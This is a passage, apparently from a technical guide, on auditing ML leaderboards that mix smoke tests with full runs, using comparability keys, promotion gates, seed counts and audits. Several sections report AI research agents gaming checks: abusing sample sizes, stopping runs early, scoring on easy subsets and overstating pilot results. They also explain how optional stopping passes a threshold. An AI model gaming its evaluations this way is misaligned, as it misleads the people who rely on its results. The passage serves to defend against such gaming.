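| Full run | 3,080 | 3,080 | 3,080 | yes | yes | yes |
| Killed early | 2,000 | 3,080 | 3,080 | no | no | yes |
| Shortened in advance | 500 | 500 | 3,080 | yes | no | no |
| Longer run stopped at 3,080 | 3,080 | 10,000 | 3,080 | no | yes | no |

In the last row, the model has had the right amount of training but on the wrong schedule. With a cosine schedule over 10,000 steps, the learning rate at step 3,080 is still 78% of its peak, so the loss doesn't include the gain from the cooldown. Each comparison alone passes one kind of faulty run, but requiring all three numbers to be equal rejects all of these runs.

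As a small fix, `run_probe` could return the steps completed and the steps planned along with the loss, and the harness could add the required number of steps. In another trace that Prime Intellect published, the agent ran its early screens for 2,400 steps and later used 3,100 by default. Every finished run in either batch would pass a check that compares steps completed with steps planned, so only the required number could distinguish the two batches.

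The required number must come from a file that neither the agent nor its launch program writes. If the harness copies the planned number into the required field, the two always match. The checker that reported 41 of 41 runs complete had this fault.

Zhuang, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Evidence*, take a similar precaution with agents' code and experiment plans. Before seeing the agent's output, a reviewing model lists the information the next step needs, so the agent's omissions can't directly influence the list. The harness then compares the list with the output. But the reviewer and the agent are copies of the same model, GLM-5.2, so they may overlook the same things.

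The same check works for test items, using the number scored, the number requested and the number in the full test. The FIRE-Bench agent sent 500 prompts, but its parser could read only 182 replies, so the number requested was right and the number scored was far too low.

### Choosing the comparability key

The key should contain everything the protocol fixes and leave out whatever the candidates compete on. The candidate's code stays out because a leaderboard exists to compare different code. In Prime Intellect's contest, the target loss and the eight seeds belong in the key because the protocol fixes them, while the number of steps stays out because it is the score. In autoresearch, the five-minute limit and the hardware belong in the key, and the number of steps only shows how fast each candidate trained.

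Overgrid uses a much stricter key because it compares players in matched pairs of games. The new player and its control must have the same map, random seed, visible cards, home position, seat, starting player, rules, game length, search budget and seed for random choices. Matching removes a lot of noise, but it works only for games deliberately run as pairs.

A key that is too loose allows rankings to reverse again. Wong's fast mode trained on 1,000 signal recordings and 1,000 noise recordings for three epochs, while the full mode began with 4,000 of each and five epochs. Wong's best reported fast-mode AUC was 0.822, after many rounds of improvement. The first trial of every full-mode campaign scored between 0.886 and 0.890. A table that doesn't record the mode would rank all these first trials above the best fast-mode result. Wong warns that the two sets of scores are not comparable.

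A key that is too strict splits the table into groups that can't be compared with each other. If the key includes the exact graphics driver version and 20 full runs are spread evenly over four versions, only 40 of the 190 pairs of runs can be compared, and the table has four separate winners. Including the date or the candidate's commit in the key could leave every row in its own group.

It is usually better to start with a key that is too strict, because missing comparisons are easy to notice, while a key that is too loose can produce a wrong ranking that looks normal. To test whether a field can be removed from the key, several different candidates can be run at both values, for example under both driver versions. Each candidate's two scores should differ by much less than the gaps the leaderboard needs to resolve. Keeping the same order under each version isn't enough, because if the new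 driver raised every score by 0.02, the order within each version would be right but a merged table could still be wrong.

The following code ranks rows within one key and rejects any row with a missing field. In this example the protocol fixes the number of steps, and a lower score is better.

```
KEY = ["purpose", "steps_planned", "train_data_hash",
       "scored_items_hash", "seeds", "schedule", "grader_version"]
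CHECKS = ["candidate", "score", "steps_done", "exit_status",
          "settings_requested", "settings_in_effect"]

# demanded_steps comes from a file the agent cannot edit,
# for example {"smoke": 100, "full": 3000}

def rank(rows, demanded_steps):
    groups, rejected = {}, []
    for row in rows:
        missing = [f for f in KEY + CHECKS if row.get(f) is None]
        if missing:
            rejected.append((row, missing))
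            continue

        demanded = demanded_steps.get(row["purpose"])
        complete = (row["steps_done"] == row["steps_planned"] == demanded)
        unchanged = (row["settings_requested"] == row["settings_in_effect"])
        if not (complete and unchanged and row["exit_status"] == "finished"):
            rejected.append((row, "failed a check"))
            continue

        key = tuple(row[f] for f in KEY)
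        groups.setdefault(key, []).append(row)

    for group in groups.values():
        group.sort(key=lambda r: r["score"])
    return groups, rejected
```

The test for missing fields comes first because a program treats two blanks as equal. Without that test, all the old rows with no grader version would form one group, even if different graders had scored them.

Smoke tests can still be ranked against one another here, because they have their own required length and their own group. A 500-step probe is rejected under either label. A real version would check test items and seeds the same way it checks steps. It should also store the rejected rows so people can see what the loop ran.

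A key like this would have split the invented results file in the first section into two groups. One group would have contained only the model that the agent scored on an easy twentieth of the validation text. The other would have contained the full runs, with the change that scored 0.990 ranked first. The promotion gate determines whether a candidate with a comparable score also gets a place in the ranking.

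### How existing tools treat partial runs

One way to protect a leaderboard is to keep smoke-test scores out of the log. PyTorch Lightning, a library that manages training loops, has a `fast_dev_run` option that checks for bugs by running one batch of data, or a chosen number of batches. Lightning AI notes that this option also turns off the loggers and checkpoints, so the score won't reach the experiment tracker unless the user's own code sends it there.

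PyTorch Lightning's *Debug your model (basic)* also shows how to shorten a run by setting `limit_train_batches` and `limit_val_batches`, for example to train on 10% of the data and validate on 1%. These settings leave the loggers on, so the short run's score is logged in the same place as a full run's.

Other tools save the partial score and mark it. lm-evaluation-harness's *CLI Reference* describes `--limit` as "For testing only", but the program still saves the result. It stores the limit with the scores, along with four random seeds, a Git commit, the date and details of the computing environment, according to the source code in the harness's *Entry Points*. A leaderboard script can then reject any row that has a limit.

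A partial run can also have an empty limit. The `--samples` option lets a user choose individual test items by number. It can't be used with `--limit`, and the settings block that stores the limit has no entry for it, so a run on three chosen questions would show the same empty limit as a full run. Counting the individual answers is safer, if the user has told the program to save them.

Optuna, a hyperparameter search library, can stop weak-looking trials early, which it calls pruning. In *test_optimize.py* from Optuna 4.1.0, one trial reports a score of 1 at its first step and then stops. Optuna marks the trial `PRUNED` but still stores 1 as its value, in the same field as a completed trial's final score. Another test, *test study*, checks that Optuna raises an error if the best value is requested when no trial is complete, so a pruned trial can't be selected as the best within Optuna.

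Pruned trials can rank first in an exported table. By default, the Optuna function `trials_dataframe` exports all trials, with columns for the value and the state but none for the step at which a trial stopped. Sorting this table by value produces a mixed leaderboard. Keeping only rows with the state `COMPLETE` removes the pruned trials, but not a smoke test that ran as an ordinary trial, because Optuna marks a trial as complete when its function returns a score, even after only 100 training steps. The missing steps are easy to recover for pruned trials, since Optuna's *User-Defined Pruner* explains that each trial keeps its intermediate scores with their step numbers.

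Ray lets a user add the result of an outside run to a search and flag the run as pruned or failed. Both flags are false by default, so a user who forgets to set them records a partial run as a complete one.

SMAC3, another search library, lets the user choose how to pick the incumbent when trials have different budgets. In version 2, `any_budget` picks the best score at any budget, as a mixed leaderboard does. The default, `highest_observed_budget`, picks the best score at the highest budget reached so far, and `highest_budget` accepts only scores from the maximum budget.

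MLflow, an experiment tracker, gives each run a status such as `FINISHED`, `FAILED` or `KILLED`. A 100-step smoke test that ends normally is `FINISHED`, just like a full run. A leaderboard can use this status for its exit-status field, but the builder still has to store the number of steps the protocol requires.

### Two designs for agents' records

Wong's harness takes record-keeping away from the agent. A language model proposes changes and a second program carries them out, but a separate control plane keeps the record and decides which changes to keep. Each trial works like this:

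1. The control plane writes a small file to mark the trial as pending.
2. The language model proposes one change, and the second program edits the code.
3. The control plane checks that the edit changes something and touches only permitted files.
4. The second program runs the training.
5. The control plane reads the score from the log and marks the trial as kept, discarded or failed.
6. It adds one record to the results file and deletes the pending file.

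If the process crashes, the pending file remains, and the next campaign can't start until someone has recorded the failure. Wong ran 1,445 trials this way on six tasks. For comparison, Wong ran two campaigns with a loop that recorded only valid trials, and 43 of the 50 trials left no record. That number depends on the choice of tasks, since every trial failed in one of the two campaigns.

The hash of the starting files was especially useful in a later experiment with 15 campaigns. It showed that the script had not returned to its original state between campaigns, and Wong reran all 15. But the rerun scripts deleted the faulty records, and the new campaigns reused the old names. The control plane never overwrites a record, but other programs could still alter the file. A leaderboard should keep invalid rows, mark them as invalid and give reruns new names.

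The core fields in Wong's record cover the proposal, edit, log, score and decision, but not the number of steps, the amount of training data or whether the trial ran in fast or full mode. The hash covers only the files the agent may edit, so the same `train.py` has the same hash in both modes. Wong reports complete provenance for all 1,445 trials, which means each record has five ID numbers. The harness computes all five from the trial's ID, so a record can have complete provenance and still lack the facts needed to compare its score.

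Zhuang and colleagues, at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, concentrate on which runs can support a conclusion. Their agents adapt published methods to the company's recommendation models. Each run must pass four execution gates:

- The code makes the change that the agent proposed.
- The prescribed run finishes.
- The comparison follows the evaluation protocol.
- The adaptation keeps the central mechanism of the published method.

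A run that fails a gate stays on file for debugging, but it can't support a lasting claim. It makes sense to treat smoke tests the same way. The second gate requires the prescribed run, so a run that an agent shortened should fail it even if the program exited normally.

In addition to passing the gates, a claim needs evidence that the change caused the result. From 14 candidate claims, the system produced eight records of useful changes and one warning about a change that repeatedly failed, and it withheld the other five. Each record includes the background, change, result, evidence and conditions under which the finding applies. All 34 source files that the records cite still matched their stored hashes.

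Zhuang and colleagues also found that the last round was worse than an earlier one in 22 of 30 adaptations. A system that stored only the final state would have lost its best result in those 22 cases, which is a good reason to keep a record of every round.

Reusing the records was harder. A controller that combined fixed rules with a language model had to decide whether each finding applied to a new task. It chose to apply a finding in four of 64 test cases, and only one of those choices matched the reference answer. Its overall accuracy was 67.2%, below the 79.7% it would have scored by rejecting every finding. The test set was small and unbalanced, but the result is a reason not to ask a language model whether two scores are comparable. Ordinary code can decide that by checking whether the fields in their comparability keys are equal.

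## When a candidate may enter the ranking

Good run records make it possible to distinguish smoke tests from full runs on a leaderboard. The leaderboard also needs a rule, called the promotion gate, for deciding which candidates get a full run and which results count.

### The procedure

1. Before any candidate runs, fix the full protocol: the training length, data, test items and seeds, and the lead a candidate needs over the incumbent.
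2. Give every candidate a smoke test at one common fidelity, and rank the smoke tests only against one another.
3. Promote the top few.
4. Run them and the incumbent in full, all on the same seeds.
5. Rank only the full runs. A candidate becomes the new incumbent if it leads by at least the amount fixed in step 1.

Here is one round with invented losses (lower is better). The smoke tests used one seed and the full runs averaged eight.

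| Candidate | Smoke test | Full run | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.70 | 3.283 | 4 |
| Q | 3.72 | 3.276 | 1 |
| R | 3.73 | 3.281 | 3 |
| Incumbent | 3.74 | 3.280 | 2 |
| S | 3.79 | none | none |
| T | 3.95 | none | none |

P had the best smoke test and the worst full run, so a loop that promoted only the top smoke-test candidate would have kept the incumbent and missed Q. S and T stay unranked, because placing them at the bottom would imply that they are worse than P, which nobody has tested.

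How many candidates to promote depends on how well the smoke test predicts the full run. Calibrating the smoke test, as described earlier, shows how large a difference in scores has to be before it means much. The loop can then promote every candidate within that distance of the best score. If that is more candidates than the budget allows, the smoke test is probably too short.

The required lead has to be set before the results are known, because it is easy to find reasons for a smaller one after a favorite has just missed it. The winner's curse also applies here. Among three equally good finalists, the best average overstates true performance by 0.85 standard errors on average. Anyone who wants to publish the winner's average should run the winner again on new seeds.

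### Successive halving

Successive halving, the standard way to split a budget among many candidates, has several screening rounds, whereas the procedure above has one. As the chapter *Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning describes it, the method trains every candidate on a small budget, discards the worst, gives the survivors a larger budget, and repeats. Each budget level is called a rung. One candidate in η survives each rung, where η is a constant, and its next budget is η times larger.

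With η = 2 and eight candidates, one round looks like this:

| Rung | Candidates | Steps each | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

The round takes 32,000 steps, half of what eight full runs would take. Full runs of four candidates picked at random would also take 32,000 steps, so halving tests twice as many candidates with the same compute. The round's total assumes that every rung trains from scratch. Continuing from saved models would cut it to 20,000 steps, but only if the learning-rate schedule allows a run to be extended.

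The last rung of standard halving trains a single candidate in full, which leaves no other full run to rank it against. For a leaderboard, it is better to stop cutting while two or three candidates remain and to train them in full alongside the incumbent. The 15 runs in the table have four different lengths, so a log that sorts them all by loss mixes runs that aren't comparable.

Halving can lose the best candidate through bad luck. Suppose its true error at some rung is lower than every other candidate's by at least Δ, and each measured error has a standard deviation of σ. An exercise in the chapter shows that the chance of dropping it at that rung is at most

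η × Φ(−Δ / (√2 σ))

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With η = 2, the limit is 16% if Δ is twice σ and 3.4% if it is three times σ. Short runs are usually noisier, so most of the risk is at the first rung.

The formula accounts only for noise. A slow starter really is behind at the first rung, so extra seeds only make its elimination more certain. In one of the chapter's runs of halving on a small image classifier, all eight candidates had an error of 0.9 after two epochs, which is the chance level. The smoke test gave no basis for choosing among them, so the program promoted the first four in the list. The winner of that run reached an error of 0.279. In the next run, some candidates had begun to learn by the second epoch, and the winner reached 0.147.

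In another printed run, where lower scores are better, one candidate led another after four epochs (0.268 against 0.308) but trailed it after eight (0.229 against 0.181). Both survived the four-epoch cut. If there had been room for only one, the program would have dropped the one that did better after eight epochs.

The log won't show that a better candidate was dropped, because that candidate never gets a full run. In the earlier example of crossing curves, if only one of models A and B survived a cut before 9,000 steps, it would be B, and the final loss would be 0.10 higher than with A. One way to detect this is to occasionally run a randomly chosen dropped candidate in full. If these candidates often beat the finalists, the first rung is too short.

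Hyperband, which the chapter also describes, runs several rounds of halving with different starting budgets. With η = 3 and a full run of 27 epochs, 27 candidates start with one epoch, 12 others with three and six others with nine. Another four train for all 27 epochs with no screening. Each group uses about the same amount of compute. A slow starter in the last group can't be eliminated early, but few candidates are in that group.

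### How many seeds a comparison needs

In the contest to reach a loss of 3.28 in the fewest training steps, Prime Intellect accepts a record only if the mean loss of eight runs on fixed seeds is below 3.27859. It estimates that the chance of passing this stricter threshold by luck is about one in a thousand.

We can estimate from those numbers how much the loss varies between seeds. The margin is 0.00141. A normal variable falls at least 3.09 standard deviations below its mean one time in a thousand, so the standard deviation of an eight-run mean must be about 0.00046. Multiplying by √8 gives a standard deviation of about 0.0013 for a single run. This estimate assumes that passing "by luck" refers to a recipe whose true mean is exactly 3.28.

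Suppose two recipes truly differ by Δ and each runs on *n* seeds of its own. The chance that their averages come out in the wrong order is

Φ(−Δ / (σ√(2/*n*)))

With σ = 0.0013, this gives:

| True difference | Wrong order, 1 seed each | 3 seeds each | 8 seeds each | Seeds each for at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 39% | 32% | 22% | 37 |
| 0.001 | 29% | 17% | 6% | 10 |
| 0.002 | 14% | 3% | 0.1% | 3 |

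The last column is *n* = 2(1.645σ/Δ)², rounded up. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds, so the leaderboard's organizers have to choose the smallest difference they want to resolve before they set a budget.

Running both recipes on the same seeds usually reduces the number of seeds needed, which is why several of Prime Intellect's agents rebuilt their screening around shared seeds. If the two recipes' scores have a correlation of ρ across seeds, the required number is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces ten seeds to five. The correlation is likely to be high for a small change in settings, but it may be close to zero for a change in architecture, because the same seed can then produce quite different starting weights.

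The one-in-a-thousand figure applies to each attempt. If an agent submitted 100 unrelated recipes that all had a true mean of 3.28, the chance of at least one passing would be nearly 10%.

The same calculation applies when the candidates are research agents, except that each "seed" is a whole campaign. In *ALPHALAB*, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment stage of a research system built at Morgan Stanley five times from identical inputs. The best language model from each run scored between 0.964 and 1.020 bits per byte, with a standard deviation of 0.025. They also ran this stage once without the playbook, a file of lessons that the agents add to as they work. That run scored 0.9941, which they report as 2.5% worse than the full system's 0.9697. But the five full runs averaged 0.994, about the same as the run without the playbook.

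The playbook may still help. Hogan and colleagues would need six campaigns of each kind to detect a true difference of 0.024 with at most a 5% chance of getting the order wrong. At $150 to $200 per campaign, model fees for all twelve would total about $1,800 to $2,400, plus GPU costs. Hogan and colleagues say their single-run comparisons are only indicative.

### Who runs and scores the full run

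An agent can choose which candidate to submit and launch the full run, but it should not control the seeds, the stopping point or the scoring. In Prime Intellect's contest, one command trains the recipe eight times and writes a log with the exact source code and all eight losses. A separate program, which the agent cannot change, checks the mean. Prime Intellect set this up because agents in earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test and stopped runs too early.

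An agent can exploit the choice of sample size without reporting a single false loss. Suppose a recipe's true mean loss is exactly 3.28, and the measured average must be below 3.28 to pass. An agent that has to run eight seeds before checking the average passes half the time, but one that may check after every run and stop as soon as it passes succeeds within eight runs 80% of the time.

The fixed seeds also stop an agent from resubmitting a borderline recipe until it draws lucky seeds, because a rerun on the same seeds gives almost the same result. A smaller loophole remains, because over many submissions an agent could collect changes that happen to suit those eight seeds. A final check on seeds that no agent has used would catch this.

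The comparability key should include the acceptance rule. The public leaderboard accepted the contest's starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but the same recipe needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's check. That 40-step difference is as large as Claude Opus 4.8's final lead over GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. The claimed human record of 2,600 steps was submitted to the public leaderboard, so the gap between it and the agents' results may be off by a similar amount.

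AlphaLab's agents finish writing their own scorer before the experiments start. A Builder writes the code, and a Critic that has not seen the Builder's reasoning checks it for leaked test data and errors in the metric. If the Critic finds no critical problems, a Tester writes and runs a set of tests. Hogan and colleagues cap the number of rounds because a model told to find faults will always find some.

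On a road-traffic forecasting task, the Critic found two faults, one of which could, in rare cases, let a model's input include the period it was supposed to predict. The Builder fixed both, the code passed 23 tests, and the process took about 40 minutes. Hogan and colleagues then gave every run on that task the same scorer. It checks that a score covers all 6,034 forecasts in the test set, so a score from the ten-forecast smoke test that precedes each experiment can't be mistaken for a full result.

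This arrangement protects against mistakes better than against tampering. The agents that run the experiments have full command-line access, and Hogan and colleagues list the lack of a sandbox as a limitation. A weak model can also get the metric wrong. GPT-5.1-mini ran 33 language-model experiments with a faulty conversion to bits per byte, and its scores ranged from zero to infinity. It diagnosed the problem only after using up its budget. Testing the conversion on one model with a known score would have revealed the fault before the first experiment.

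For most loops, a simple setup is enough. The agent submits its code, and a process under another user account runs the training and scoring. The agent receives the result but cannot write to the scorer or the leaderboard.

### Rerunning the incumbent when the fidelity rises

Very short smoke tests may work best early in a loop, when most ideas are bad, and longer ones later, when the remaining candidates are close. In Adaptive Proxy Evaluation, Baskaran and colleagues put the smoke test in a layer outside the agent. This layer scores every candidate under identical conditions and raises the fidelity as the search narrows. They argue that scores can't be trusted to compare candidates if each candidate defines its own evaluation. A weak smoke test promotes candidates that fail later, while a strong one takes too much compute to run on every candidate.

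The system reached a mean error of 0.1354 on a ventilator pressure prediction task in a single 12-hour run, beating all earlier methods. This shows the design can work, but one run on one task provides little evidence of how much the adaptive smoke tests contributed to the result.

Each time the fidelity rises, the incumbent's old score becomes a smoke score from a different protocol. Suppose the incumbent had a loss of 3.60 after 2,000 steps and would have 3.45 after 4,000. The loop moves to 4,000 steps, and a candidate that is worse by 0.05 scores 3.50. It replaces the incumbent because 3.50 is better than the old 3.60. Until someone reruns the incumbent at 4,000 steps, any candidate less than 0.15 worse can replace it. If the new protocol is harder, for instance because it adds difficult test items, the loop can instead reject candidates that are better than the incumbent.

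Rerunning the incumbent takes one extra run per seed at each increase. The loop must also either rerun the other candidates still in contention or drop their old scores from the comparison. Rerunning the incumbent on new seeds also removes any luck in its original winning score.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) take similar care in *ArchPilot* when their scoring formula changes. Their agents screen each candidate by training it for one epoch on 10% of the data, then testing it on ordinary validation data, on data with added noise, and with some input features hidden. The screening score is a weighted sum of the three results. Some candidates also get a full run. Once five candidates have both scores, the system adjusts the weights so that the screening scores predict the full-run scores better.

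After a significant change in the weights, the system recalculates every candidate's screening score and restarts the search from the best ones. Recalculating takes little compute because the system has stored the separate measurements, but a change in training length would require new runs. When the system compares a new version with the one it came from, it uses full scores if both versions have them and screening scores otherwise, to avoid comparing a full run with a smoke test. The system turns off screening when little time is left, so the remaining budget goes to full runs.

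On the 75 tasks of MLE-bench, a set of data science competitions, ArchPilot placed on average 61% of the way down the human leaderboards, compared with 65% for the best rival system tested. ArchPilot differs from its rivals in more than its screening, so the gain doesn't measure the value of screening alone. Five pairs are very few for fitting three weights, and they come from candidates that the system chose for full training, which may not be typical. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the fit may be unreliable on noisy data and that a restart can discard a promising candidate.

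### Rules that keep pilots out of the results

Three research projects from 2026 set rules for when a pilot result may count, and a leaderboard could use the same rules.

SIBYL, the multi-agent research system whose drafts sometimes presented pilot results as general claims, sorts evidence into five stages: a finished run, a pilot signal, evidence ready for analysis, evidence ready for a paper, and an audited claim. The writing agent now works from a list of claims marked by stage and may not move a claim to a higher stage. After the trouble with the language-model speed-up methods, SIBYL also adopted numerical limits. A result on fewer than 500 problems must carry the label "pilot", and a central claim about combining methods needs all 1,319 problems and three seeds.

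In a different SIBYL project, one measurement returned exactly 0.0 for 26 of 27 saved models. This failure led to the rule that a pilot rated not ready must be followed by repairs, never by a larger run. Wang and colleagues present these rules as lessons from their own system's failures and have not tested them on other systems.

The materials discovery study set its rule before launch, in a plan sealed with a public hash. The plan excluded the two smoke-phase agents. They had worked with 1,731 structures, while the 16 agents in the main study had 12,499, so including them would have mixed fidelities. The plan also set a minimum of 10,000 production cycles for simulation results and required at least 50,000 to support a final claim. Agents could screen with fewer cycles, and some used a tenth of the minimum.

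In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, a separate controller reran every agent's headline result from its saved files before scoring. These reruns couldn't catch an error in the source database. Fifteen of the 16 agents chose the same best material, and the simulations reproduced its score very closely, but the database entry was missing some of the material's ions, and the simulation counted the resulting empty space as storage. The eight agents that had to pass extra checks did no better here than the others. A full run can therefore confirm a score under the protocol even when errors in the protocol's data make that score wrong.

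*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) used software to keep its pilot separate from the full analysis. It examined whether reviewers of code written by AI agents point to existing code elsewhere in a project more often when the project is large. Farrag first ran the entire analysis on 60 of about 4,100 code repositories. The pilot had to pass a list of checks, including an independent validation and two separate implementations of every statistical model. A program then stored hashes of the measuring tool, the statistical code and the settings. Later stages do not run if any of those files has changed, and the pilot's estimates do not count as findings.

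One of Farrag's main results shows why it helps to fix a threshold early. Farrag had decided in advance that a difference between AI-written and human-written code would be negligible if its interval stayed below a ratio of 1.25, and the upper end came out at 1.2490. The result would mean very little if Farrag had chosen the threshold after seeing that number. Fixing it early still gave incomplete protection, because Farrag froze the plan privately after seeing estimates from an earlier round of the study, and a hash can prove that a file hasn't changed but not what Farrag knew when writing it.

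### What a gate costs

Gates use compute that could have gone to new ideas, and they reject some real improvements. Whether a gate is worth the compute depends mostly on the length of a full run. Suppose a loop has 100 candidates and a smoke test uses a twentieth of the compute of a full run. The smoke tests together use as much compute as five full runs. Running three finalists and the incumbent in full on eight seeds each adds 32 runs, for a total equivalent to 37 full runs. Without a gate, running every candidate once in full would take 100 runs, and each score would come from one seed.

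The loop can often use fewer than 32 confirmation runs. If it runs the three candidates and the incumbent on three seeds each, drops the two weakest candidates, and then runs the remaining candidate and the incumbent on five more seeds each, it needs 22. This is safe as long as nobody declares a winner before both have finished all eight seeds. A loop with runs as short as autoresearch's can skip the screening round, but extra seeds are still worthwhile when results are close.

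A gate can also waste compute by running its checks in the wrong order. In one SIBYL project, a 54-minute pilot showed that a method meant to save time made the program about 15 times slower. According to the system's own review, a ten-minute speed test would have shown the same thing.

Losing small gains is harder to avoid. A recipe with a true mean of 3.279 meets Prime Intellect's target of 3.28, but by the estimate above it has only about a 19% chance of passing. A looser threshold would accept more such recipes, but also more that don't meet the target.

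A loop can keep candidates that narrowly fail the gate on a separate list, outside the ranking, and test them together. For example, if five changes each lower the loss by 0.0005, confirming one of them would take about 37 seeds per recipe. If the gains add up, all five together lower the loss by 0.0025, which two seeds per recipe can detect with the same 5% risk. The gains may not add up, so the combined recipe has to go through the gate like any other candidate. Later runs can remove one change at a time to see which ones matter.

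The best agents in Prime Intellect's experiment worked in much this way. They held on to weak signals until they could test them properly, while weaker agents discarded small gains that did not meet the threshold on their own. When Claude Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but useful together. A gate that tests one change at a time would reject both changes in such a pair.

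Some evidence suggests that strict checking reduces exploration. In the materials study, the eight agents with enforced checks showed 10 exploratory behaviors, such as modifying structures or trying to disprove their own claims, compared with 17 for the other eight. The difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.14), and all 16 agents had the same budget, so any time spent on checks left less for other work. A loop can limit any loss of exploration by leaving smoke tests unrestricted and applying the strict rules only to candidates about to enter the ranking.

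Accepted changes also need retesting. After each new record, Prime Intellect's strongest agents tested the recipe with individual parts removed, one at a time, and dropped those that no longer helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record because a new normalization step had made them useless.

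## How to audit and repair a table that may be mixed

Run records and promotion gates protect only new rows. A leaderboard may already hold hundreds of rows from before anyone recorded steps or test items. To audit those, someone has to work out from the logs how the loop produced each score, and then rank the rows again.

### The audit in order

1. Save a copy of the table as it stands, and collect the lowest-level records that survive, such as training logs, individual test answers and job-scheduler entries. A summary file may contain the same mistake as the table.
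2. Recompute each score from those records with newly written code.
3. Group the rows by steps completed, running time and test items scored, plus any other fields of the comparability key that the logs reveal.
4. Rank the rows within each group only.
5. Count the pairs that change order, and separately the pairs that no longer have matching runs to compare.
6. Rerun the leaders of every group in full, including groups at the bottom of the old table.
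7. Publish the old and new tables side by side.

Here is an invented example with accuracy scores. The protocol requires 3,000 training steps and 2,000 test items.

| Old place | Candidate | Old score | Steps | Minutes | Items scored | Full rerun | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.84375 | 3,000 | 58 | 32 | 0.7620 | 5 |
| 2 | B | 0.8125 | 3,000 | 58 | 32 | 0.7920 | 3 |
| 3 | C | 0.8060 | 3,000 | 63 | 2,000 | 0.8055 | 2 |
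| 4 | D | 0.7785 | 3,000 | 63 | 2,000 | none | 4 |
| 5 | E | 0.7510 | 3,000 | 63 | 2,000 | none | 6 |
| 6 | F | 0.6120 | 100 | 7 | 2,000 | 0.8390 | 1 |

The logs show that A and B answered only 32 items, F trained for only 100 steps, and C, D and E were full runs. Of the 15 pairs, four compare runs of the same fidelity. The other 11 stay undecided until the reruns, after which nine of the 15 pairs reverse order. Seven of the nine have a gap of more than 0.026 in the new table, which is about two standard deviations of the difference between two scores on 2,000 items each. The gaps in the other two (A against D, and B against C) are too small to tell which run is better.

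F is the best candidate but was last in the old table, so an auditor who reran only the top three rows would have missed it. Rerunning C is a check on the harness. C's old score was sound, and the new score is nearly the same, which suggests that the harness hasn't changed since the first run and that D and E can keep their old scores.

The auditor's own code needs a similar check in step 2. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, audited benchmarks for methods that find which part of a large web application caused a failure. For two of the applications, one benchmark ships two versions of the input tables, and its program reads a different version from the one its documentation describes. The auditors' first runs used the version the program reads, and they noticed only because a method called BARO scored 0.576 on one application, where its creators had reported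 0.95. On the documented tables, BARO scored 0.960.

The choice of tables also reversed a comparison between two methods on the same application. CIRCA led RCD by 0.315 with the documented tables and trailed it by 0.096 with the others. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so either result alone would have looked like solid evidence.

### The arithmetic test

A score of 0.84375 is impossible on a test of 2,000 equally weighted items, because it would take 1,687.5 correct answers. The nearest possible scores are 0.8435 and 0.8440. On 32 items, 27 correct answers give exactly 0.84375. An auditor could therefore have suspected candidate A's row from the score alone, without opening a log.

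Brown and Heathers introduced this kind of check in 2017 as the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) and used it to find errors in psychology papers. If 25 people answer a question in whole numbers, their average must be a multiple of 0.04, so a paper that reports an average of 3.47 has a mistake somewhere.

For a leaderboard, the test takes a few lines of code:

```
def possible(score, decimals, n_items):
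    # Could a whole number of correct answers round to this score?
    nearest = round(score * n_items)
    margin = 0.5 * 10 ** -decimals + 1e-12
    return any(abs(k / n_items - score) <= margin
               for k in (nearest - 1, nearest, nearest + 1))

possible(0.84375, 5, 2000)   # False
possible(0.84375, 5, 32)     # True
```

Running it with `n_items` set to 1, 2, 3 and so on shows that the smallest test that could have produced A's score has 32 items.

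Many smoke-test scores pass this check, though. B got 26 of 32 items right, a score of 0.8125, which is also the score for 1,625 out of 2,000. About half of the possible scores on 32 items are also possible on 2,000, as are all scores on 100 items. Any score rounded to three decimals or fewer would also pass, so a leaderboard should store unrounded scores or, better, the number of correct answers.

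A score can also fail the test for reasons other than mixing. The average of eight runs on 2,000 items each can be 0.84375, since that is 13,500 correct answers out of 16,000. Partial credit and unequal weights also allow values that a simple count rules out. The test doesn't work for a loss or a running time, which can take any value.

When a row has several scores from one test, a single set of right and wrong answers must be able to produce all of them. *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) presents a program that looks for such a set. Suppose a test has 100 positive and 1,000 negative examples, and a model gets 81 and 850 of them right. Its accuracy is then 0.8464, its sensitivity (the share of positives it finds) is 0.81, and its F1 score is 0.4894. If someone changes the accuracy to 0.8474, or assumes 110 positives, no set of answers produces all three scores.

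Kovács and Fazekas applied such checks to over 100 papers on finding blood vessels in retinal photographs, and found a flaw in how papers handled the circular area that the photograph covers. This flaw biased the ranking of algorithms in almost all the papers. They could find it without rerunning any of the methods because the papers reported several scores and the size of the public test sets was known.

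### Planting a smoke row

The arithmetic test covers old rows. An auditor can check whether the current pipeline still mixes fidelities by sending a labeled smoke test through it and seeing whether the leaderboard ranks the result.

The planted run should have a score good enough to come first, because a mediocre one could be ranked without anyone noticing. It should also go in at the start of the pipeline, as a real short job, since a parser or logger may lose the label before the score reaches the table. All this belongs in a copy of the system, where no agent can mistake the planted run for a new incumbent. Four variants cover most of the problems described earlier:

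| Planted run | What a sound pipeline does |
|---|---|
| Smoke test with a winning score, labeled as smoke | Leaves it out of the full-run ranking |
| The same run with the purpose field blank | Rejects it |
| Smoke test under the name of a candidate that already has a full run | Keeps the full-run score |
| Full run with a winning score | Ranks it first |

The last row is a control. A pipeline that ignores all new runs would pass the first three tests and fail only this one. A pass applies only to the current code, so rows written by an older version still need the audit.

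### An agent graded half the time

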